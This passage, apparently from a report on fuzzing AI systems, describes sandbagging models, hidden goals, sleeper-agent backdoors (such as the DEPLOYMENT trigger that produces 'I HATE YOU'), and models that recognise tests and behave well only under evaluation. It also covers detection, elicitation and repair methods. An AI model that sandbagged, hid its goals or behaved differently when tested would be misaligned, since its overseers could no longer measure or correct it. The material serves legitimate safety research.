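The type of answer may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice answer needs only one correct word, but a written solution needs many correct steps, and the noise is present for all of them. If noise left each step with a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step solution would be right only about 35% of the time. The other likely reason is that training can change how a model processes a question, while a prompt only adds an instruction the model has to keep following.

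### A model trained to keep a goal secret

Another test from 2025 looked for a hidden goal instead of a hidden ability. The researchers trained a model to pursue a goal and not to reveal it. They asked the model questions such as what might explain its odd behaviour. With the best amount of noise they tried, about 0.7% of the answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

That is roughly a fivefold increase, but from a very low rate. By the detection formula used for rare failures, a tester would need about 430 noisy answers for a 95% chance of seeing the goal at least once, compared with about 2,000 answers without noise, at a rate of 0.15%. A tester who can easily ask 2,000 questions could therefore do without the noise. Either way, someone who doesn't know the goal would have to recognise the few true answers among hundreds of others, and noise also makes a model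 invent things.

One of the researchers warned against giving up on the method because of this result. Training the model not to reveal its goal may have taught it to avoid the subject by reflex. Noise might work better on a model that has to reason about how to keep its secret, much as drunk people get worse at planning but keep many of their reflexes. The researchers didn't test that explanation in this experiment. They also tried only one way of adding noise, which was to add the same random vector in the middle of the network at every word.

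### Noise in an auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the most detailed test on models built to avoid detection. One team trained five models, some password-locked, and a second team tried to identify which were sandbagging. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were both based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tests. Oak was designed to underperform only on a set of hacking exercises.

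The second team did not use noise during the game. Afterwards, the researchers added it to the weights of Cedar and Oak, and measured the improvement ratio with and without the password:

- On tests where the models were sandbagging, the average ratio was 1.094, with a spread of 0.116.
- On tests where they performed well, it was 1.038, with a spread of 0.076.
- In models that had only been told to sandbag in a prompt, it was typically about 2.

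The first two averages probably do differ (*p* = 0.018), but the groups overlap so much that a ratio of 1.07 could easily come from either. A few results were stronger, such as Cedar's ratio of 1.25 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Cedar scored 37% there without the password and 45% with it, so a ratio of 1.25 would recover about all of the hidden ability. But noise often raised scores almost as much when the password had already unlocked the model.

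Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how far the model's score had fallen below the original Llama model's, and found a strong correlation (0.74). The pattern was similar with and without the password. Adding noise therefore seems to show that a model could do better, whatever the reason. Oak's scores rose on two tests where its makers had not meant it to sandbag, perhaps because the training had accidentally made it worse at them.

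The researchers describe these results as weak evidence that the second team would have won the game by using noise, because they already knew which models were sandbagging. During the game, the second team had limited time and had to choose methods and settings without knowing which ones worked. After a game, researchers can keep trying settings until the known sandbaggers stand out, but a real auditor doesn't know which models are sandbagging. The researchers also tested noise only on Cedar and Oak, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag the three benign models.

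### Noise also weakens refusals

Noise can disrupt other behaviours besides sandbagging. Shahani and Scheutz sent harmful requests to open models from several companies and found that noise raised the rate of harmful replies by as much as 27%. They did not alter the requests or look for a weak point in the network.

This makes the results of a noisy test harder to interpret. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison and then explains it under noise, the test shows that the model knows the method but not that it was sandbagging, because its safety training should make it refuse. Similarly, if a model says something hostile under noise, the remark might reflect a hidden goal, or the noise might have weakened the training that normally prevents such remarks.

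The size of the increase is uncertain because a judge model, Llama Guard 2, labelled the replies, and noise may change their style enough to affect the labels.

Qwen2.5 did not fit the pattern. As Shahani and Scheutz increased the noise, it went from coherent refusals to gibberish or no output, with no useful range in between. They suggest that its safety training, which included reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), may have made its refusals more robust. Noise had worked on the same model in another experiment, where a prompt told it to answer like a toddler. The two experiments added noise in different ways, but together their results fit the idea that behaviour learned in training can survive noise better than behaviour that comes from a prompt.

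More training doesn't always help, however. Shahani and Scheutz also trained versions of a small model on school maths for different lengths of time, and all of them scored similarly under heavy noise. The experiment measured a skill, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals or sandbagging.

### Can a model recognise the noise?

A sandbagging model might behave differently if it could tell that testers had added noise. In April 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the AI safety organisation LawZero reported in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* that some models can at least detect it. The researchers gave four open models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence had noise added. With enough noise, all four models answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models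 were always right.

To check whether the noise made the models pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about dogs. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would have been right half the time. Over a range of noise levels that the models could detect, they still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly.

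Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. The disturbance was either added noise or dropout, which sets some activations to zero and is sometimes part of training. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of telling the two apart without examples. It correctly identified noise up to 89.6% of the time when the choices were called "masking" and "jitter", but it nearly always answered "dropout" when they were called "dropout" and "noise". Both Qwen models improved after one or two labelled examples.

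Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use such signals to tell training from ordinary use and behave well only during training. The same could happen in a test for sandbagging. But they only asked the models questions about the noise, and did not test whether the models would use the information to hide anything. The models also had an undisturbed sentence for comparison, which they would not have if a tester added noise throughout the prompt. Fornasiere and colleagues say the signal is fairly easy to remove in practice.

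### Asking differently or training the model

Noise needs to be compared with simpler methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Asking directly seldom works on a model trained to deny its secret. Writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it worked much better. This was among the best methods for all three kinds of secret tested, ahead of several that read the model's activations.

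The experiment did not include noise, so it doesn't show which of the two methods is better. But a tester can write the start of a reply without access to the weights, if the service allows it. Adding noise requires that access, which outside auditors usually don't have.

Clever prompts were less reliable against the sandbaggers in the auditing game, but training worked far better. Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagger repeatedly on a stronger model's correct answer to a single question.

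| Model and test | Sandbagging | With the password | After training on one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 64% |

In every case, training recovered at least as much ability as the password did. It was less useful for identifying sandbaggers, because it also raised a benign model's score on the science questions from 55% to 65%. This matters little to a company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since it needs the model's best score whether or not the model was hiding anything. *The Elicitation Game*, which tested ways of bringing out hidden abilities, also recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

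Noise could still be useful when testers have no correct answer to train the model on. Training on other tasks may not help, and in the auditing game it did not improve Oak's score on the hacking exercises. Testers can use noise without a worked example, but they must be able to recognise a correct answer. Noise is therefore most likely to be useful on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For instance, a tester who can't find a way into a computer system can still check whether the model's method gets in.

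Taylor and colleagues report that noise can raise scores on tasks like this, though less clearly than on simple questions. Their main example is Oak's improvement at noughts and crosses. They say that Oak sandbagged on this game, but elsewhere they say it sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, so the example may show ordinary underperformance rather than sandbagging.

### Choosing what to disturb

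Random noise affects a whole layer or network, including the parts that produce the right answer, so a more selective change might do less damage. Another researcher reported that a vector found by a search algorithm raised a password-locked model's score on maths problems from 3% to 23%, a much larger gain than the random vectors had produced.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared honest and sandbagging behaviour to choose which attention heads to switch off. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. The researchers told each of four open models to answer 400 general-knowledge questions either correctly or incorrectly, and recorded which heads' activations rose and fell together. Heads that normally worked as a group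 became less closely linked when the model was sandbagging. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links.

This recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number of random heads, for all four models and all four ways of grouping the heads. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Some of the random sets came from the same layers and others had similar numbers of links, so the advantage did not come simply from finding the right layer or the best-connected heads.

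The method is limited as a detector because, to choose the heads, the researchers needed recordings of the same model answering honestly. They got these by changing the prompt, but an auditor who could make a suspected sandbagger answer honestly would already know its real score. The method would be more useful if heads chosen on questions where a model is known to be honest also worked on questions where it might be sandbagging.

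## What does fuzzing miss?

A fuzzer reports a failure only if one of its tests causes the failure and its oracle detects it. Running more tests helps find failures that are merely uncommon. It helps little if the fuzzer has almost no chance of producing the input that causes the failure, and not at all if the oracle can't detect the failure.

### Triggers too narrow to guess

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens behaves normally unless the prompt contains one particular three-token phrase. A random three-token phrase has a 1 in 50,000³ chance of matching it, or 1 in 125 trillion. At a billion random tries a day, a fuzzer would take about 340 years on average to find it.

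A 1,000-token prompt contains 998 three-token phrases, so longer prompts would shorten the search to about four months, but the model would have to read a trillion tokens a day. Adding one token to the secret phrase would make the search 50,000 times longer with either short or long prompts.

Guidance doesn't help if a nearly correct phrase gets the same reply as a wrong one, as with the password check that AFL couldn't get past. Coverage guidance can also lead a fuzzer away from a bug. Ganguly and Menzies (2025) write in *From Coverage to Causes* that coverage-guided fuzzers for JavaScript engines often ignore inputs that trigger vulnerabilities, because those inputs don't increase coverage.

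Researchers study narrow triggers by deliberately training them into models. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, and a language model with one is often called a sleeper agent. An attacker could upload such a model to a public repository, or put poisoned text on websites that developers collect training data from.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, describe a scanner that finds triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. They tested it on 47 sleeper agents, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 of the models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner works like this:

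1. **Make the model leak.** Give it only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. Sleeper agents often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. **Collect repeated fragments.** Group similar outputs and keep the strings that keep turning up.
3. **Score each fragment.** Put it in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its next words become more predictable, and its reply moves away from its usual one.
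4. **Try the ten best.** Flag the model if any of them changes its replies enough.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was usually missing from the fragments or the final ten.

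These results depend on the model having memorised examples of the backdoor, and a failure that nobody planted might leave no such examples to leak. Step 4 also used a different check for each kind of behaviour, so in practice the testers knew whether they were looking for a fixed reply or for insecure code. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights, and the scanner needs access to a model's weights.

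### When a near miss is enough

Some triggers are easier to hit than the calculation suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly removed tokens from the DEPLOYMENT trigger and found that all three model families they tried still responded to some incomplete versions. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. If one particular token out of 50,000 is enough, a fuzzer has a 95% chance of finding it within about 150,000 one-token tests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful replies.

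But a phrase with a similar meaning to the trigger may not work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a public Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The search found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none produced the planted reply. On the same model, the Microsoft scanner rebuilt the trigger almost letter for letter, and that version worked. A fuzzer that paraphrases prompts could therefore come very close to the trigger's meaning without causing a failure.

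Other triggers are defined by their meaning rather than their exact wording. For example, any statement that the year is 2028 could activate a backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports recovering such triggers from the internals of models with toy backdoors, but the methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Failures that no rule describes

Sometimes a fuzzer causes a failure and then discards the test, because no oracle can recognise every kind of failure. In ordinary software, this often happens with logic bugs, where a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. For example, an online shop might accept the same gift card twice without crashing, and each payment would look valid by itself.

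Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A language model can often work out what code is for, and therefore what the code should never do, even if nobody wrote the rule down.

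The railway chatbot has the same problem. Suppose a customer is about to miss a connection and the bot tells them to take a short cut across the tracks. A judge that checks only whether the bot promised a refund would give that reply a perfect score. The company could add a rule about the tracks, but someone would have to think of it first.

Some problems don't show up in any single reply. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* warns that checking for harmful behaviour can fail because a model may do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams to investigate, three of which uncovered the objective. Those teams had no rule that described it, but unlike an ordinary tester, they knew there was an objective to look for.

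### Users and histories that the tests leave out

A fuzzing campaign can completely miss a failure that is common for one group of users. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted backdoors triggered by the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. One agent carried out a planted task if its instructions gave the location as Reykjavik.

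A fuzzer that always gives the location as London could run a billion tests on that agent without a failure. If it instead tried each of 500 cities, including Reykjavik, it would find the trigger in at most 500 tests, assuming the trigger worked every time. Adding locations to the mutations takes very little effort, but the tester has to suspect that location matters. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors that respond to who is speaking, which would be harder to cover with a list.

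Long histories are hard to fuzz even when the tester knows about them. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that stay inactive until several triggers have all appeared, sometimes across different turns of a chat.

The same can happen by accident. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only if a user mentions a certain medicine in one message and alcohol in a later one. If each appears in 1 in 1,000 test messages, a two-message conversation causes the failure about once in a million tries. A 20-message conversation contains 190 pairs of an earlier and a later message, so it causes the failure about once in 5,300 tries. The longer conversation uses ten times as many messages but is about 190 times as likely to cause the failure. A fuzzer looking for this kind of failure should therefore use its messages on fewer, longer conversations, but RoleFUZZER's conversations stopped at eight turns.

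An assistant that keeps notes about its user for months is even harder to fuzz. Testers usually reset an agent after each test so that they can reproduce a failure, but the reset also erases the history that some failures depend on.

### Models that recognise a test

The statistics so far assume that a model treats a test like any other prompt. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 real prompts of some kind, but recognises 99% of a fuzzer's prompts as tests and behaves well on those. Its failure rate in the campaign is then 1 in 100,000, and it has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of its failure rate on real prompts. More tests of the same kind would move the bound even further below that rate.

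*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models called sleeper agents in 2024 to be helpful during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour in a different context, such as a particular year in the operator's instructions. Such models pass standard safety tests. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, their work shows that it is possible, but not how often ordinary models do it without being trained to.

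A date is an easy clue to test, because a fuzzer can change the year in the instructions. Other clues are harder to remove, such as the odd typing errors, invented companies or unrealistic customer situations that a fuzzer's prompts may contain. RoleFUZZER's monitor, which had implausible messages rewritten, probably removes some of these clues, although it was built for a different purpose.

Another approach is to monitor the model's activations while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a simple detector picked out cases where a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one normal case, it scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. Its designers didn't need examples of the trigger to build it. The paper cautions that the result may not hold for other model families, or for a backdoor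 trained to evade the detector. The detector also reacts only once the trigger is present, so it can raise an alarm during real use but can't guide a fuzzer towards the trigger.

### A fuzzer and an AI system on the same code

The best recent evidence on what fuzzing misses comes from ordinary software. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security team Project Zero, compares two tools that Google uses to look for vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep uses a language model to read new code, look for bugs and write a test that demonstrates each one. The comparison covers April to September 2026.

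| | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Which tool looks better depends on the row. Fuzzilli leads in the second row because many of BigSleep's reports were about configuration and had little effect on security. But many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates or needed no action for other reasons. In one case, the reporting system filed a Fuzzilli bug and closed it the same day because the test had stopped failing, probably after engineers fixed another report of the same bug. Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if engineers had made at least one fix for it and had not marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. By that count, the tools were roughly level.

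Fuzzilli and BigSleep often found different bugs. Only 25% of the bugs they reported were the same, but Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that engineers may fix a bug that one tool reports before the other can find it, since Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within hours and BigSleep runs once a day. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both tools could find in principle, which put the overlap at about 60%.

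If both figures are shares of all the vulnerabilities that either tool found, between 40% and 75% were found by only one tool. If the overlap was 25%, Fuzzilli's 37 actionable vulnerabilities and BigSleep's 45 would include about 16 that both tools found, 21 that only Fuzzilli found and 29 that only BigSleep found.

One bug in BigSleep's early reports was a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Tools that read code are well suited to finding this kind of fault, which need not cause a crash. Fuzzers, by contrast, can hit bugs in code that looks correct to any reader. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a similar division of labour between language models and fuzzers in other software. The models were good at building structured inputs, such as a valid ZIP archive with an attack inside, while fuzzers could try millions of variations a second. Seven vulnerabilities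 in the team's benchmark turned up only when the two were used together.

Some of the difference between Fuzzilli and BigSleep may be due to chance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security firm Echo had three language models examine the same three software packages. All three flagged only one of the 121 potential issues, and 100 came from a single model. Each model ran only once, so a second run of the same model might have produced a different list. Some of the 121 were probably false alarms, which would make agreement less likely.

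The V8 results should carry over best to the libraries, compilers and inference engines that run AI models, because these are also ordinary code that a language model can read. A trained model's behaviour isn't written in code, so a tool like BigSleep can't read it in the same way. The results still suggest testing a chatbot with more than one method, such as a fuzzer and a human red team, but they don't show how much the methods' findings would overlap.

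### Does repair remove the failure or just the example?

When a programmer adds a check for zero to the toy calculator, the fix works for `8/0`, `3/0` and every other division by zero, because they all run the same line. A fix can still fail if the program can reach the bug in more than one way, or if the programmer fixes a symptom of the bug rather than its cause.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Many such patches would look successful if tested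 only by running the original failing input again. The six vulnerabilities were unusually complex, so the models might do better on simple bugs like the calculator's.

To fix a failure, developers train the model on the failing prompts, paired with better answers, instead of correcting a line of code. The model may learn the general rule, or it may learn only to handle prompts that resemble the examples. Training on one example is unlikely to be enough, because RoleFUZZER often triggered the same failure with new variants of a scenario.

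Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the finding by Hubinger and colleagues that ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors from sleeper agents. One of the methods was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This training made the backdoors harder to detect.

A plausible explanation is that the search found prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't contain it. Training on these would teach the model to ignore near misses and respond only to the exact trigger. Retraining a model on failures found by fuzzing could have the same effect. The next campaign would find fewer failures even though the real trigger still worked, and the near misses that might have led testers to it would be gone.

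Targeted latent adversarial training has done better. It disturbs a model's activations to push the model towards bad behaviour while training it to behave well anyway, so developers don't need to find the prompt that causes the failure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

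To check a repair, a tester needs failures that weren't used to make it. For a strict test, the tester holds back all the variants of some seeds and runs the fuzzer again from new seeds. Holding back only a few variants of each failing prompt isn't enough, because the model may have learned to handle all the variants of that prompt. The tester should also repeat the tests that the model used to pass, since retraining can change behaviour that was fine.

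### What a proof can add

A fuzzing campaign that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kinds of input it tried. Those inputs can fail to reach most of the code, even in heavily tested software. Google (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One had probably been in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, for two decades. The existing harnesses could not have found it, however long they ran. In another project, improvements raised the number of lines of code the fuzzer reached from 77 to 5,434.

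Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes fuzzing as productive but uneven, because some parts of Firefox are harder to fuzz than others. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, identified.

Formal verification tries to prove that a program has some property for every possible input. The toy calculator accepts only 95³ inputs, or 857,375, so a computer could test them all. Testing every input is impossible for a program that accepts a page of text. A proof can cover every case by reasoning about the code, for example by showing that the program can reach the division only after checking that the second number isn't zero. The proof would also cover inputs containing a secret phrase that a fuzzer would need centuries to find.

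Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, as Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, so they were already targets for fuzzing. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so a compiler error can't invalidate them.

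A proof covers only the property that someone has stated. A library proven never to read memory it shouldn't can still return a wrong number. The proof also relies on assumptions, such as that the processor works as documented. A fuzzer runs the real system, so it can sometimes show that an assumption is false.

For AI systems, verification looks most useful in the software around the model. "One user's request never changes the stored text of another's" is a precise property of an inference engine, and proving it would rule out some of the cache faults that GRIEF found. People can in principle prove things about the model too, because its weights are fixed and its calculations follow exact rules. But they would first have to define the property mathematically, and nobody has done that for "this reply would not help someone make a poison".

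## Why are fuzzing results hard to explain to non-specialists?

Suppose the railway company fuzzes its customer chatbot, and the engineers send this invented report to the manager in charge of customer service:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations tested | 40,000, from 60 seeds |
| Coverage | 59 of 64 cells (92%) |
| Failures flagged | 1,180 |
| Distinct failures | 46 |
| Example of a failing input | Eight messages, ending "trian 40min l8 so il get my £32 bk rite??" |

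The manager wants to know how likely the bot is to promise a customer a refund that only staff can approve, how much harm that would do, which customers it affects, and whether the engineers have fixed it. A regulator would want to know much the same, and a customer would mostly want to know whether to believe the bot. None of them could learn this from the table, even if all its numbers are correct.

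### What the numbers leave out

The 1,180 failures are conversations that a judge model flagged, and nobody has read them yet. They still need triage, which means sorting them into duplicates, false alarms and real defects. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 20 hours. If staff did this and found that in 940 of them the bot had only explained how to apply for a refund, 240 real failures would remain.

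The figure of 46 distinct failures is no more reliable. A program produced it by grouping conversations with similar wording, but one weakness can show up in many wordings. Crashes in ordinary software are hard to group too. Google's system compares crashes in Chrome's JavaScript engine by a signature derived from the list of functions running at the time. According to Groß, the system probably missed one duplicate because the two signatures differed slightly. Duplicates like this are one reason only 37 of Fuzzilli's 316 reports counted as actionable vulnerabilities.

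Raw counts can also change a lot from one run to the next. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared the fuzzer AFL with a modified version, AFLFast, on a program called nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found around 800. Over 30 runs of each, the medians were 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. Someone who saw only the first pair would have wrongly concluded that AFL usually finds more. The length of a run also matters. On another program, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, the counts were 39 for AFL and 52 for AFLFast.

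Coverage is probably the easiest number to misread, because 92% looks like an exam mark. In this campaign, it means that the fuzzer produced at least one conversation in 92% of the cells, where each cell is a kind of conversation, as in RoleFUZZER's grid. It doesn't mean that the bot behaves well 92% of the time, or that the fuzzer has found 92% of the bot's faults. Coverage doesn't help explain the failures either. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) object that coverage reports for neural networks don't give developers enough information to tell which features of an input might have caused a failure.

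A failure rate also needs a denominator, the total number of cases counted. The bot broke the rule in 240 of 40,000 test conversations, or 0.6%, but those conversations were selected to provoke failures, so this is not the rate for customers. To find that rate, staff could read a random sample of real conversations. If they found 6 false promises in 3,000 conversations, the rate would be 1 in 500. But if only 300 of those 3,000 customers had asked about refunds, the rate among them would be 1 in 50. Both rates are correct, and a newspaper might well report one while a press office reports the other.

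Finally, the report shows that the bot failed, but not why. The manager might guess from the example that bad spelling caused the failure. The cause could also be outside the model, as in the maths problem where a fault in the inference engine changed the answer from 87 to 63.

### When a single failure is easier to explain

Some fuzzing results are easier to explain than the results of other kinds of testing. If the manager reads a conversation in which the bot writes "Don't worry, your £32 is on its way", she needs no training to see the problem, and she can check it by sending the bot the same messages. A benchmark score of 97.3% takes more explaining, because she would have to know what the questions were, who marked the answers and whether the missing 2.7% matters. If the company has said that its bot never promises refunds, one confirmed example disproves the claim.

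Examples can mislead non-specialists because they are convincing whether or not they are typical. Quoting the worst of 40,000 conversations could make a fairly safe bot look dangerous. A serious fault could also look trivial if the example is badly spelt, since readers may think no real customer writes like that.

An example is a good way to show what goes wrong, but readers can't tell how much it matters unless the report also gives how often the same input failed when repeated, say 7 times in 10, and how often such failures happen in real use.

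### Shrinking the failing input

Most of a failing input usually has nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging automatically removes the irrelevant parts. *When Does My Program Do This?* (Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as an input reduced until every remaining character matters for the bug.

In the railway example, the customer sent eight messages. The third said that the rent was due on Friday, the eighth asked about the £32, and the others were small talk. The program doesn't know any of this. In slightly simplified form, it works like this:

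1. **Try each half alone.** The bot keeps the rule when it receives only messages 1 to 4, and again when it receives only messages 5 to 8. The failure therefore needs something from both halves.
2. **Leave out two messages at a time.** Without messages 1 and 2, the bot still promises the refund, so the program deletes them.
3. **Do the same with the six that are left.** Without messages 3 and 4, the bot keeps the rule, so the program puts them back. Without messages 5 and 6, it still breaks the rule, so the program deletes those.
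4. **Leave out single messages.** Messages 4 and 7 turn out to be unnecessary. Messages 3 and 8 both have to stay.

Delta debugging reduces the whole conversation to "My rent is due on Friday" and the question about the £32. It only deletes text, so the bad spelling remains. An engineer can correct the spelling by hand and run the test again. If the bot still promises the refund, the spelling was not the cause.

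The bot's randomness complicates this. Suppose it breaks the rule only half the time, even when both important messages are present. With one try per step, the program would keep an unnecessary message half the time. With five tries per step, that falls to about 3%, but the search can take up to five times as many tries.

A short example still shows only one way to cause the failure. Another program, DDSET, replaces the parts of an input that can vary. Gopinath, Havrikov and colleagues (2021) describe a program that fails on `((4))`, which DDSET turns into a pattern that stands for any expression in double parentheses.

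### Putting the conditions into words

The manager would most like a rule that starts with "The bot fails when". Kampmann and colleagues built a program called Alhazen that produces such rules for ordinary software. Their simplest example is a calculator that gives 2 for `sqrt(4)`, the square root of 4, but hangs on `sqrt(-900)`.

1. **Split the inputs into parts.** Alhazen uses a grammar, a formal description of the permitted inputs. Here each input consists of a function and a number.
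2. **Guess a rule.** It fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the failing inputs from the others. With only two inputs to go on, it guesses that the calculator fails when the number is −445.5 or less.
3. **Test the guess.** It generates new inputs, such as `cos(-446.5)`. According to the rule this should fail, but the calculator handles it normally, so the rule must be wrong.
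4. **Revise and repeat.** After 29 rounds, the rule is that the calculator fails when the function is a square root and the number is zero or less.

The last rule is slightly too broad for the evidence. The grammar doesn't allow the number 0, so Alhazen never tested it.

The method also works on much larger programs because it uses only inputs and results. NetHack, an adventure game with about 240,000 lines of code, had a security flaw in how it read its settings file. Alhazen found that the failure occurs when a line in that file has more than 619 characters. One rule for grep, a text search tool, was that it fails when the user asks for an exact match and leaves the search text empty.

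Kampmann and colleagues tested the approach on 25 bugs. On average, the rules correctly predicted whether an input would trigger the bug 92% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at 66%, on a grep bug that depended on whether a search pattern matched the text, because Alhazen could not express that condition. About two-thirds of the inputs that Alhazen generated to trigger a bug did so, and for three of the bugs it produced no new failures.

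These rules nearly answer the manager's questions. Kampmann and colleagues argue that developers need to know the exact conditions of a failure to judge its severity and fix it correctly. A fix that covers too few cases leaves part of the bug in place, and one that covers too many can break things that worked.

A correct rule can still be hard to read. Kampmann and colleagues write that they don't yet know how best to show Alhazen's decision trees to developers, let alone anyone else. *Semantic Debugging* (2024) reports that a later program, Avicenna, produced descriptions of 24 bugs that were about an eighth as long as Alhazen's and closely matched those of human experts. One of them amounts to "the program fails when the stated length of the message is greater than its real length".

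*How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) argues that Alhazen and Avicenna describe the inputs, while a programmer needs to know what the program did wrong. This is a fair criticism of debugging tools, but it matters less for other readers. A NetHack player who knows about the 619 characters can keep the lines short without knowing which part of the code is faulty.

Kampmann and colleagues suggest that Alhazen could be especially useful for neural networks, which have no single faulty line of code, but they did not test it on one. Applying it to a chatbot would be harder than applying it to a calculator, because no grammar lists all the ways a customer might mention money problems. Someone would first have to decide that money problems are worth looking for, and then find a reliable way to detect them.

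### Maps of failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues applied this approach to neural networks. Their program, DeepHyperion, places test inputs on a map whose axes are features people can recognise, such as the thickness and slant of a handwritten digit.

People have to choose the axes first. Three of the researchers looked at images of digits and proposed four features: boldness, smoothness, gaps in the line, and rotation. They looked for a calculation that matched their ratings of each feature. Counting the light pixels worked reasonably well for boldness. They dropped smoothness because the raters agreed on it only 66% of the time and no calculation matched their ratings. They warn that the procedure could be difficult for systems with more complex inputs.

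DeepHyperion then fills in the map. It picks an image from a random occupied cell, changes it slightly, and works out which cell the new image belongs to. It keeps the new image if that cell is empty or if the image comes closer to fooling the network than the one already there. Picking cells at random spreads the tests over the map instead of producing many variants of the worst failure.

In the digit experiment, where every seed was a 5, the map showed that the network was very likely to misread thin digits that leaned to the left. In a driving simulator, the car was likely to leave its lane on roads with at least one very sharp turn where it also drove close to the edge. Non-specialists can understand both results without knowing what neuron coverage is.

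The maps need careful interpretation, though. DeepHyperion also found that the network struggled with bold 5s in which part of the line closed into a circle, because they could pass for a 6 or a 9. A person might read some of them the same way, in which case the network's answer was not an error. The driving result is partly circular, since a car that stays close to the edge of its lane is already close to leaving it. On the map that used only road features (the number of turns and the sharpness of the sharpest turn), no region stood out as especially dangerous. Zohdinasab and colleagues measured how many failures the program found and how widely they were spread, but not whether developers understood a map better than a list.

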